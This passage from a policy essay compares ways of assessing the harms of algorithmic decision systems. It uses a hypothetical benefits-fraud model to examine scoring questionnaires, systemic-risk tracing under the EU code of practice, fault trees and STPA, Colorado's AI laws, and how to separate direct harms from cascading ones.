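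The current weights may differ, but 20 impact questions now share 52 points, an average of 2.6 each, so no single question can count for much more. Even an "irreversible" answer worth 8 points would be less than 5% of the maximum score.

On the same completed form, the system scored 4 points each for connecting to other IT systems, drawing data from several sources and taking input from a device with an internet or telephone connection. On the inferred scale, each of these counts as much as an irreversible effect on a person. At least 25 of the department's 54 points came from questions about data, and 15 from the section on impact.

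Some of those 15 points come from a benefit that the tool counted as a risk. The department gave itself 2 points for a "moderate" effect on health and well-being because it expected the assistant to spare staff repetitive work and make them happier in their jobs.

### When the department doesn't know

The Secretariat instructs departments to "select the lowest score option" when nobody knows the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department that can't say whether it has an audit trail gets no credit for one. It is incautious for the risk questions, because a department that hasn't studied a harm receives the same points as one that has shown the harm to be mild.

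Suppose the benefits agency has never followed up with the families whose payments it stopped. It doesn't know how the suspension affects their rights, health or finances, how long the effects last, or whether they can be reversed. If each of those five answers would have scored 4 with follow-up but scores 1 without it, the total falls from 98 to 83. The new total is 49%, which puts the agency at Level II because it never checked what happened to the families.

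This rule can reasonably be defended because many answers are unknown at the design stage, and assuming the worst would send half of all first drafts to Level IV. Departments must also repeat the form before launch, when they should know more, and expert reviewers check the answers. If a reviewer finds a discrepancy that requires an updated form, the review stops until the department has dealt with it.

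However, peer review starts only at Level II. On the current form, a department with 42 points or fewer is at Level I and has no reviewer, so if low guesses kept its score down, no reviewer would catch them. The rule would be safer if departments could choose the lowest option for an answer they don't know in the first draft but had to choose the highest in the final version, because they would then have a reason to find out the answer.

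The 2024 draft lets a department answer "undetermined" to only one question, which asks whether the training and test data match the clients the system will serve. The department must then explain why it can't tell. The same option would suit the question on reversibility.

### Good data handling can offset a lost home

Adding the points together creates a deeper problem. Suppose the agency's engineers drop two outside data sources, cut the links to other IT systems and use less sensitive records, and the data score falls from 26 to 12. The total is now 84 out of 169, just under 50%, and the project moves to Level II. The agency has improved its security and privacy, but the model is wrong as often as before and the same number of families lose their homes.

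A system with the maximum score on all 20 impact questions and no points elsewhere would have 52 points, or 31%, which would put it at Level II. A harmless system with the worst possible data handling would score slightly higher, at 55 points.

No real project looks like either of these. A system that can ruin people usually deals with vulnerable clients and personal data, and it collects points for both. Supporters of scoring can also reply that the total is for sorting projects, not judging them. Both points are fair, and they explain why the tool may sort most systems sensibly. But the agency in the example isn't extreme, and the total still decides whether a human has to look at its cases.

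Raw totals are also hard to compare over time. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a machine-learning model that helps manage Employment Insurance work had a raw score of 30 and was rated Level I. In another, a system that ranks claims for recalculation had a raw score of 27 and was rated Level II. The two forms probably had different maximums, since 30 out of 126 is 24%, while 27 reaches the 26% needed for Level II only if the maximum is nearer 100.

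The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, an early version with about 57 questions, reported more than a single total. It showed separate results for effects on individuals and entities, effects on government institutions, data management, procedural fairness and complexity. A reader could therefore see a severe effect on people even when the result for data management was good. The method for EU-funded researchers goes further by rating each right separately.

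### Override rules

An organisation can keep the questionnaire and still stop this kind of offsetting by adding an override rule, under which a single answer can set a minimum level or end the project, whatever the total score. The British driving test works this way. A candidate can make up to 15 minor faults and pass, but a single serious fault, such as driving through a red light, means failure however well they drive otherwise.

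Heavier weights can't replace an explicit rule. For an "irreversible" answer to put a project at Level III when it scores no points elsewhere, that answer would have to be worth about 172 points, more than the roughly 165 available from all the other questions combined. Rather than assign a weight that large, the department might as well write the rule explicitly.

One question in Canada's questionnaire comes close to an override. The 2024 draft asks whether the department plans to use the system in a way that would pose undue risks to clients, as defined in an annex to a separate directive on digital services, but it doesn't specify what happens if the answer is yes. HUDERIA's test for incompatibility with human rights can stop a system, but HUDERIA doesn't require a score that the test could override.

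For the benefits agency, a suitable rule might be that any project with an irreversible effect on someone's home, health, liberty or basic income is at least Level III, whatever deductions apply. A human would then have to make the final decision even if the agency's score fell to 84 or 83.3. If the rule also counted a suspended payment as a decision, an investigator would have to look at the flag before the money stopped.

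Almost any system can do something irreversible to somebody. A delay in renewing a passport can make a person miss a parent's funeral, and if that were enough to trigger the rule, almost every project would start at Level III and the levels would mean little. The rule therefore needs a threshold, and the choice of denominator matters as much as the number. If wrong flags lead to 50 evictions a year, the rate is one in 2,000 among all claims and one in 20 among the households that the model wrongly flagged. With a threshold of one in 1,000, the evictions would trigger the rule only if the rate were measured among the wrongly flagged households. That measure is better here because those households bear the harm, and a large number of correctly handled claims shouldn't dilute the rate.

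An override also makes the result depend heavily on one word. An official who knows that answering "irreversible" brings in the deputy head has an incentive to choose "difficult to reverse" instead. Someone outside the project should therefore check that answer at every level, including Level I, where Canada currently requires no reviewer.

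## The systemic-risk view: trace the pathways to large-scale harm

A list of rights or a questionnaire covers one organisation's system at a time. Supporters of the systemic-risk view expect the worst harms to come from cascades and from common-cause failures at organisations that rely on the same model, so they want the analyst to trace how such harms could happen.

Suppose ten benefits agencies, each the size of the one in the example, buy the same fraud model. Each year there is a 2% chance that the provider sends out an update that makes the model flag large numbers of honest claimants. The probability of all ten agencies going wrong in the same year is therefore also 2%. If they used ten unrelated models, each with the same 2% chance of failure, that probability would be 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 100 million billion.

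The average is 0.2 agencies a year either way (10 × 0.02). Ten careful assessments, one per agency, would therefore report the same expected harm whether or not the agencies shared a model. But an agency in trouble can normally borrow investigators from its neighbours, and a family that loses its flat may find a hostel place in the next town. Neither works if the neighbouring agencies and towns have the same problem in the same week.

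*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues for tracing pathways to harm from the most advanced AI models too, because developers mostly publish measurements of what a model can do. A model that writes convincing phishing emails could contribute to a power cut, but whether it does depends on who uses it, whom they attack and what defences they meet.

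### The EU's code of practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns this view into a procedure. Independent experts drafted the code, which came out on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show they comply with the AI Act.

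The Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That impact must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for instance through companies that build products on the model.

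If ten agencies used a faulty fraud model, the harm would probably fall outside this definition, however many households lost their payments, because sorting benefit claims doesn't require the capabilities of a frontier model.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, sets out what a signatory must do before it puts a model on the market:

1. **Identify the risks.** The provider lists risks that could come from the model and works out which are systemic. Four are always included: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
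2. **Write scenarios.** For each systemic risk, the provider describes how it might come about.
3. **Model the pathways.** The provider builds on the scenarios, tests the model, gathers outside evidence and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The provider compares the model with risk tiers that it has defined beforehand, mainly in terms of capabilities, and leaves a safety margin.

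If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the process. Article 27, by contrast, allows a deployer to report a terrible result and still proceed.

The weakness is that the provider decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers must set their limits in advance, which stops them from relaxing a limit to suit a launch. That protection is only partial, because a provider may update its framework if it records what it changed and why.

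The provider explains its decision in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must cover the results of the risk modelling, the assumptions about how people will use the model, and the risks with and without safeguards. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The benefits agency could do the same, for example by stating that its assessment lapses if investigations start taking longer than ten weeks. The public sees much less, since providers publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

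### Cascading and irreversible risks in the code

The chapter lists six characteristics that contribute to making a risk systemic, two of which relate closely to impact analysis. A risk is "compounding or cascading" if it can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions. It is "difficult or impossible to reverse" if it causes changes that are permanent or would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to undo.

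Both characteristics help a provider decide whether a risk belongs on its list, except for the four risks that are always on it. Listed risks are then rated by probability and severity, not by these characteristics, and the chapter's glossary doesn't define severity. No rule requires a wider safety margin for an irreversible harm than for one that can be quickly repaired.

This can mean the words add little information. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a document that follows the code's process, introduces its four key risks by their "potential for cascading effects, asymmetric impact, and/or difficulty of containment". Because of the "and/or", a reader can't tell which of the four are expected to have cascading effects.

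Irreversibility has a clearer role in incident reporting. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, but ten days to report a death. A death is also irreversible, so the shorter deadline presumably reflects how quickly a failed power grid causes other failures.

### Fault trees and event trees

The code requires "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't specify a method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is. Most of the candidate methods come from older industries. The US nuclear regulator's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system.

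To build a fault tree, the analyst starts with the harm and works backwards. For the ten agencies, the harm might be that thousands of honest households go without money for three weeks or more. The analyst then asks what would have to happen to cause this, joins the causes with AND or OR, and repeats the question for each cause until reaching failures that somebody can prevent or measure.

Here, the harm occurs only if a faulty update goes live AND the payments stay stopped. They stay stopped if nobody notices the fault for weeks OR if nobody has the authority to release the money in bulk. Engineers call the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm minimal cut sets. There are two here: a faulty update that nobody notices for weeks, and a faulty update when nobody has the authority to release the money in bulk.

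The faulty update is part of both combinations, so preventing it protects against both. The provider could send every update to one agency a month before the other nine. A bad update would then usually affect only one agency, and its nine neighbours could help.

An event tree runs forwards from a single event. The analyst lists the safeguards that should respond, splits the tree into success and failure at each one, gives each branch a probability and multiplies the probabilities along each path. If the faulty update makes the model flag 30% of claims, up from 5%, and all the extra flags are wrong, about 4,800 more households across the ten agencies lose their payments each week. In a normal week, about 190 flags are wrong.

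The first safeguard is that staff notice the jump within a week. There is a 70% chance that they do; otherwise they notice after four weeks. The second is that the agencies have the authority to release the payments in bulk. There is a 50% chance that they have it. Without that authority, every household has to wait for an investigator.

| Staff notice | Bulk release | Probability | Extra households | What happens to them |
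|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one week | Yes | 35% | 4,800 | Their money is up to a week late |
| After one week | No | 35% | 4,800 | The wait for an investigator rises from 8 weeks to 13 |
| After four weeks | Yes | 15% | 19,200 | Their money is up to four weeks late |
| After four weeks | No | 15% | 19,200 | The wait rises from 8 weeks to 28 |

The long waits come from a backlog of cases. Each agency's investigators can close about 96 cases a week, just enough in normal times. Four weeks of faulty flags add about 1,920 cases per agency, or 20 weeks of extra work.

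In the worst case, the queue stays that long until the agencies hire more people. A claimant whom the repaired model wrongly flags six months later would also wait 28 weeks, but would be missing from a list of people affected by the faulty update because it never touched that claim. At the usual rate of one eviction for every 20 wrong flags, the extra households alone would suffer about 960 evictions, compared with 500 in a normal year at all ten agencies. The true figure would probably be higher, since the usual rate is for a delay of eight weeks.

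The agencies could easily remove the two rows with long waits from the tree by writing the authority for a bulk release into their rules now. They would still catch much of the fraud if they ran last year's model over the same claims and released everyone it didn't flag.

The multiplication assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, which is doubtful. Agencies that take a month to notice a sixfold jump in flags probably also never wrote a rule for bulk release. If that branch has an 80% chance of having no such rule, the probability of the worst row rises from 15% to 24%. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume this kind of independence, though it is rarely justified. Modelling the connections properly is a lot of work, because ten variables have 45 possible pairs.

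Touzet and colleagues note that engineers often use both trees, an event tree to map the sequence of events and a fault tree to estimate the chance that each safeguard fails. They found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and finance, combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events considered unacceptable. An override rule in a scoring system serves a similar purpose.

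### Harm when nothing has failed

Leveson and Thomas (2018) object in *STPA Handbook* that both kinds of tree are built from failures, while many accidents happen when every part works as designed. For example, a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Ferries carried the cars with their engines off, so none would start on arrival, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks came.

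Their alternative is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, gives commands based on its picture of the situation, and feedback keeps that picture up to date. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The software registered the vibration as a landing and shut down the engines in mid-air.

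The method has four steps, as an earlier version of the course, Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out. For the benefits agency they might go like this:

1. **Define the losses and the boundary of the system.** The loss is an honest household's home. The system includes the model, the investigators, the payment office and the post.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The model's flag makes the payment office stop the money. Feedback comes from investigators after eight weeks and from claimants who complain.
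3. **Find the unsafe commands.** It is unsafe to stop an honest household's payment just before the rent is due. It is also unsafe to leave the payment stopped after the household has sent in proof.
4. **Work out how each could happen.** The agency posts its letters about complaints to the flats that families have already lost. Few complaints arrive, and officials conclude that the flags must be right.

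In the last step, the post office delivers every letter to the address on the envelope, the software runs normally, and no official breaks a rule. A fault tree could include the problem, but an analyst looking for broken parts would have no reason to add it.

Ten agencies sharing a model create more interactions to examine. If the model treats a suspended payment at one agency as a sign of fraud at another, a single wrong flag makes the next one more likely. A household could lose its income support, then its housing benefit and then its child benefit, even though every copy of the model was working as specified.

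Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus others, and at lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so their claim should be discounted somewhat. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google that provides some outside support. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and the company judged that the same analysis done up front would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is impressive for the effort, though preventable incidents are easier to recognise after they have happened. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities, so an agency that has to choose between two safeguards may still want an event tree.

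### Extending the method to deployers

None of the code's duties apply to the benefits agency. The chapter covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and its chairs drafted it assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to those obligations. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the code, plus xAI, which signed only this chapter. Some of them don't make models with systemic risk, and the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such companies may still sign the chapter.

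CSET reported in 2025 that Meta had said it would not sign the Code of Practice. A provider that doesn't sign still has to meet the AI Act's requirements another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission's enforcement powers begin.

Anyone who wants deployers to trace pathways therefore needs a separate argument. A good one is that the event tree depended on facts only the deployer can find out, such as how many cases an investigator closes in a week. The methods also don't require a powerful model. For example, Touzet and colleagues use an AI system that allocates health care or welfare to illustrate an early review of broad hazards, which is one of the methods.

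One argument against this is that a small agency lacks the time and expertise. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most of its model evaluations, by teams with doctorates or years of relevant experience. An agency may also not know that nine others use the same model, whereas the provider knows from its customer list.

That suggests dividing the work so that the provider traces what happens if the shared model fails everywhere at once, and each agency traces what happens to a household after its payment stops. An event tree with two questions fits on one page, and it seems reasonable to expect one from a public body that can stop people's rent money.

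### Speculation and how to check it

Every number in the event tree was invented. In a real assessment, many would come from expert judgement, which may not be much more reliable. Jackson and colleagues describe one method for cyberattacks in which analysts start from historical data, ask experts how much an AI model would change each step, and simulate the results to get a range for the yearly damage. The researchers have also tried using language models in place of the human experts.

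Analysts can't check these risk estimates against outcomes, because the catastrophes they model haven't occurred. Flood modellers can correct their models over years of observed floods, but waiting for AI catastrophes to do the same would defeat the purpose of the analysis. The scenarios are also incomplete, so adding up their probabilities gives at best a lower bound on the total risk, which is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

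Older industries have also had trouble estimating how often failures will happen. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Leveson and Thomas also argue that software and people don't fail at random in the way such calculations assume.

Jackson and colleagues accept most of this and propose partial checks. Analysts can test single steps by experiment, vary the uncertain numbers to see which ones matter, record every assumption so that someone notices when it stops being true, and compare several differently built models. Two models may give different estimates of the damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order, which is often all a decision requires. In the event tree, requiring permission for a bulk release is worthwhile whether the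 chance of noticing the fault within a week is 40% or 90%.

Refusing to calculate probabilities also has dangers. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), after an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, the agency largely gave up such calculations and relied on qualitative methods until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. This shows how easily an organisation can drop a method because it dislikes the answer, though it doesn't prove that the early figure was right or that better numbers would have saved the crew.

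The sceptic's case is also weaker for ordinary deployers than for frontier models, because the ten agencies can rehearse a faulty update, while nobody can rehearse an AI-assisted pandemic. The provider could feed a few hundred false flags into a test copy of the system and time how long the staff take to notice. The legal department can establish within a week whether the rules allow a bulk release.

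A drill can't reveal a route that nobody has thought of. The code's incident reports are a useful model for finding such routes, because signatories have to describe the chain of events that led to each serious incident. If the agencies did the same for every wrongful eviction, they could count how many followed a route already in their tree. They handle about 500 evictions a year between them, so within months they would have a reasonable estimate of what the tree was missing.

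## The after-the-fact view: fewer forecasts, more rights to correction

Under the human-rights, scoring and systemic-risk views, an organisation should predict harm before it uses a system. People who hold the after-the-fact view would rather it spent that effort on the people it has already made decisions about. They want it to tell those people that a model was involved, explain the outcome, correct wrong data and have someone with authority review the case.

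Part of their argument is that the person affected can know things the agency doesn't. The benefits agency can estimate before launch that a fifth of its flags will be wrong, but it can't tell which ones. A claimant may see at once that the second salary on her file belongs to a cousin with the same name. A right to correction lets her use that knowledge, and it works just as well if the agency's forecast was badly wrong.

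Supporters of the after-the-fact view also doubt that an impact report would do much for the person affected. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the state's first AI law, would have let the attorney general demand an organisation's impact assessment, but the public could not have obtained it from him through an open-records request.

The cost of an assessment also falls hardest on small firms, because the work is much the same however many people the system affects. If an assessment takes 100 hours at €60 an hour, the total of €6,000 comes to 6 cents per claim at the benefits agency and €30 per decision at a firm that makes 200 decisions a year.

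### Colorado's change of course

Colorado has tried to legislate for both approaches. Its 2024 act required deployers of high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. They had to describe the system's purpose, benefits, data, performance and monitoring, but the only risk they had to analyse was discrimination. They did not have to cover indirect effects or reversibility, so the benefits agency could have left out the evictions.

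Governor Jared Polis signed the act "with reservations". In his letter to legislators, quoted in Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill*, he objected to "a complex compliance regime" with "narrow exceptions for small deployers" and worried about the effect on an industry he considered important to the state.

The act never took effect. Its start date had already slipped from February to 30 June 2026 when a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Elon Musk's company xAI had sued that month, arguing that parts of the act were unconstitutional. Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

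On 14 May 2026 Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The table compares the two acts' requirements for deployers.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Every year and after substantial changes | None |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
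| Explanation of an adverse decision | The principal reasons, including how far the system contributed | A plain description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

The 2024 act already contained the rights as well as the forecasting requirements. The legislature then dropped the forecasts and weakened some of the rights. For instance, a refused applicant is no longer entitled to the principal reasons, although the attorney general's rules may add detail. The new act is stronger in one respect, because it defines meaningful human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and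 must not default to the system's output.

Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of both acts, called the first one "pretty aggressive" at the signing and said he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also points to pressure from the Trump administration against state AI laws, and compares the new approach to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970.

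That is a respectable precedent, since Americans have been disputing errors in their credit files for decades. But those errors are usually factual, such as a paid debt still listed as owed, and Colorado's correction right doesn't cover predictions such as fraud flags.

### How good is the cost argument?

The calculation for the small firm is sound, but the 2024 act had already partly addressed the problem. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not have to write an assessment if it used the system as intended, did not train it on its own data, and passed on a suitable assessment from the developer. It still had to explain decisions and hear appeals. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that the new act has no exclusion for small organisations. The repeal therefore probably saves the most work for medium-sized and large firms, and for small firms that couldn't meet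 the exemption's conditions.

Businesses also find the new duties expensive. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. He also complains that the attorney general's office has produced no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. The complaint is fair, but anyone who wants to abolish impact assessments because of their cost needs such figures too.

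Hearing appeals can easily cost a large deployer more than forecasting. The agency can't tell in advance which of its 5,000 flagged households are honest, so it has to offer all of them a review. If 40% ask for one and each review takes two hours, the reviews take 4,000 hours a year and cost €240,000 at the same wage, 40 times as much as the assessment. They may be worth the money, but a government that chooses appeals over assessments shouldn't expect to save money.

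### What the critics say

In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, objects mainly to the legislature's removal of risk-management programmes, impact assessments, reports to the attorney general and the duty of care to avoid discrimination. EPIC adds that many organisations likely to use such systems are exempt, and that people whose rights a company violates cannot sue under the act.

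The other main objection in EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026) is that most of these decisions have no adequate cure. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, he must first notify the company, which then has 60 days to fix it. He can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the cure provision expires in 2030. But within 60 days a refusal may have set off a "domino effect", and the job or flat has probably gone to someone else. The three groups want the state to require a risk assessment before deployment.

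At the benefits agency, the 60-day cure period is longer than the eight-week suspension. If the agency had failed to send its explanations, it could correct the practice within that period without helping any household whose payment had already stopped when the notice arrived.

Goodwin is more optimistic about what companies will do. The act bars developers and deployers from using contracts to shift their liability for discrimination onto each other, so both have a reason to test their systems and keep records in case somebody sues. The Colorado Privacy Act may still require an assessment too. Goodwin's view is plausible where a discrimination claim is likely. But the prospect of such a claim gives the benefits agency little reason to study evictions, which can follow from a wrong flag even when nobody has been discriminated against.

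The rules that will settle many of these points are due by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* dates the first draft to 11 August 2026, and a hearing on a revised draft followed on 26 October. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the act itself, although EPIC thinks the repeal may have removed the grounds for some or all of xAI's claims.

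### Two middle courses

A government can also require both a forecast and a right of appeal, as the US Office of Management and Budget did for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, broadly meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must document its purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data and the model, the potential impacts, the plan for reassessment, the costs, the findings of an independent review and the acceptance of the risk.

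None of those seven headings is about indirect effects or reversibility. A federal official could write about evictions under potential impacts, but nothing in the list would prompt them to. The memorandum also calls for timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

California's privacy regulations take a similar approach to businesses. According to a summary by EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a business must assess the risks when it uses automated technology for significant decisions about people, infers their characteristics by automated processing, or trains such technology on their personal information. The assessment weighs risks to consumers' privacy against the benefits of the processing, but the loss of a home is hard to classify as a privacy risk.

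From 1 January 2027, California will also require businesses that use this technology for significant decisions to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result, with some exceptions. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or personal information on 100,000 consumers or households. These thresholds address the objection about small firms more directly than Colorado's repeal did.

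The California rules cover only technology that makes decisions without human involvement. A business avoids them if a person who understands the output reviews it with the other evidence and has the authority to change the decision. This gives businesses a useful incentive to add a competent reviewer, since doing so spares them the paperwork. The rules would not apply to the benefits agency, because it is a public body and they do not cover decisions about public benefits. A similar incentive there would favour having an investigator look at the flag before the payment stops.

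### Which of the 1,000 households an appeal helps

Colorado's new act covers public benefits but excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". The benefits agency could argue that its model falls under this exclusion. A claimant could answer that stopping her payment is a decision about benefits, whatever the purpose of the software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) has asked for rules that exempt routine fraud detection where federal regulators already oversee it. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, wants the state to accept that automated sorting of cases for human review doesn't materially influence a decision. That would be reasonable if the agency kept paying while an investigator read the file, but not if the sorting itself stopped the payments.

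If the act does apply, the agency has 30 days to send the explanation. If it takes all 30, the household asks for a review a week later, and the reviewer takes two weeks, payments restart on day 51, five days before the investigator would have finished anyway. If the agency sent the explanation on the first day, payments would restart in about three weeks. But the act sets no deadline for the review, so a slow reviewer could still delay payments until the investigator would have finished.

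Many households will never appeal. If 40% of the 1,000 wrongly flagged households do, and the reviewer corrects three-quarters of those cases, the appeal right helps 300 of them. The other 700 wait the full eight weeks. If the 300 households helped were typical, they would include about 15 of the 50 evictions a year, and a quick review might prevent most of those. The number is probably lower, because a family that is ill, in debt or unable to read the letter is less likely to appeal and more likely to lose its home.

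Whether a right to correction helps also depends on the kind of mistake. The claimant with her cousin's salary on her file can have the record corrected. For many of the 400 wrongly flagged households with irregular earnings, every figure on file may be right, and the model wrongly treated uneven income as a sign of fraud. These households have nothing to correct, so they depend entirely on human review, which the agency must provide only as far as is "commercially reasonable". It isn't clear what that standard means for a public body, which doesn't compete for customers.

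A right to correction therefore works best for harms that are individual, noticed and repairable in time. Irregular earners are harmed as a group. They receive wrong flags at nearly eight times the rate of other claimants, but each household sees only its own letter. If the agency upheld every appeal but left the model unchanged, a similar number of irregular earners would have to appeal the following year.

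James Rashad Coleman, the president of Colorado's Senate and a sponsor of the 2026 act, told a story at the signing that shows how hard it can be to notice a harm. He had applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing. Two weeks later he applied for the same job as James and got it. Under the new act, a rejected applicant would at least learn that an automated system had played a part, but not how the same system had treated an applicant named James.

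Supporters of the after-the-fact view could fix part of this problem by having deployers count successful appeals, sort them by group and change the model when one group keeps winning appeals. Colorado doesn't require this. From 2028 the attorney general must report every year on enforcement actions and the cure periods he has offered, but the act does not require him or the deployers to publish how many people asked for a review, how long they waited or how many had their decision changed.

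## Where direct harm ends and a cascade begins

At the benefits agency, the stopped payment is a direct harm and the eviction is a cascade effect. Other ways of separating the two would either count the eviction as a direct harm or treat harms that the model plainly causes as distant consequences.

The choice matters little under a law that covers both kinds of harm, such as the European Union's environmental directive, but a great deal if an organisation has to analyse only direct harms or has a team for direct harms and no one responsible for the rest.

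### Five dividing rules

There are at least five possible tests for whether a harm is direct:

- Party: the harm falls on someone the system makes a decision about.
- Causal step: no other harm comes between the system's output and this one.
- Intervening decision: no other person or organisation makes a choice on the way to it.
- Time: it happens soon after the output, which here means within the eight-week suspension.
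- Control: it happens inside the deployer's own operations.

The table applies them to seven things that could follow a wrong flag at the benefits agency.

| What happens | Party | Causal step | Decision | Time | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The household's payment stops | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| The family runs out of food in the first week | Direct | Cascade | Direct | Direct | Cascade |
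| A landlord who gets rent support straight from the agency loses it that week | Cascade | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| The city's housing office sees the flag that month and refuses the family a flat | Direct | Direct | Cascade | Direct | Cascade |
| Two years later the agency's software finds the old flag and rejects a new claim | Direct | Direct | Direct | Cascade | Direct |
| The family misses an instalment on a debt to the agency, whose software adds a penalty | Direct | Cascade | Direct | Direct | Direct |
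| The landlord evicts the family in week ten | Direct | Cascade | Cascade | Cascade | Cascade |

The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), has separate headings for directly affected interested parties and other relevant ones. This is a good way to list people to consult, but it sorts people rather than harms. Using it to sort harms would make the eviction direct, because it happens to the claimant, and the landlord's lost rent support a cascade, even though the agency itself stopped that money.

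None of the standard's headings mentions cascades or reversibility, but evictions would fit under its heading for "actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts". In the introduction, ISO/IEC lists environmental harm and job losses among the concerns about AI. Both can affect people a system never makes a decision about.

An intervening human decision is a poor test of where direct harm ends, though many people would use it. They would call the eviction a cascade effect because the landlord chose to evict and could have waited. But the housing office also made a choice when it believed the flag, as it was meant to. If any human decision were enough to start a cascade, a system that only advises people would never cause a direct harm. The benefits agency could make even the stopped payment count as a cascade effect by having an official click "approve" on every flag.

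Time is a poor way to separate direct harms from cascades in software, as the American definitions from 1978 showed, and stored records make the problem worse. The claim that the agency rejects two years later fails for the same reason as the original payment, with no other harm between the flag and the rejection. A longer time limit wouldn't help much, because it would also include the eviction.

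The limit of the deployer's control is useful for deciding who should act, but it moves when the organisation outsources work. If the agency paid a bank to run its payment office, the stopped payment would happen outside the agency's operations and be wrongly classed as a cascade effect. The penalty on the old debt would be wrongly classed as a direct harm, because it happens entirely within the agency even though it follows from the missed payment. A good analyst would want to see that link.

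Counting causal steps avoids these mistakes. *Controlling Cascading Failure* makes a similar distinction for power cuts. The "directly dependent effects" of an outage are the loss of the service itself, which corresponds to the lost payment at the benefits agency. Indirect effects arise when other systems can't do their normal work "through no malfunction of their own".

Counting steps also gives an awkward result when a family with no savings loses its income. The family runs out of food within days, and many people would say that hunger is part of what losing an income means, but under this rule it counts as a cascade. An analyst can also create or remove steps by describing events in more or less detail, for instance by adding "the bank balance reaches zero" between the lost income and the hunger.

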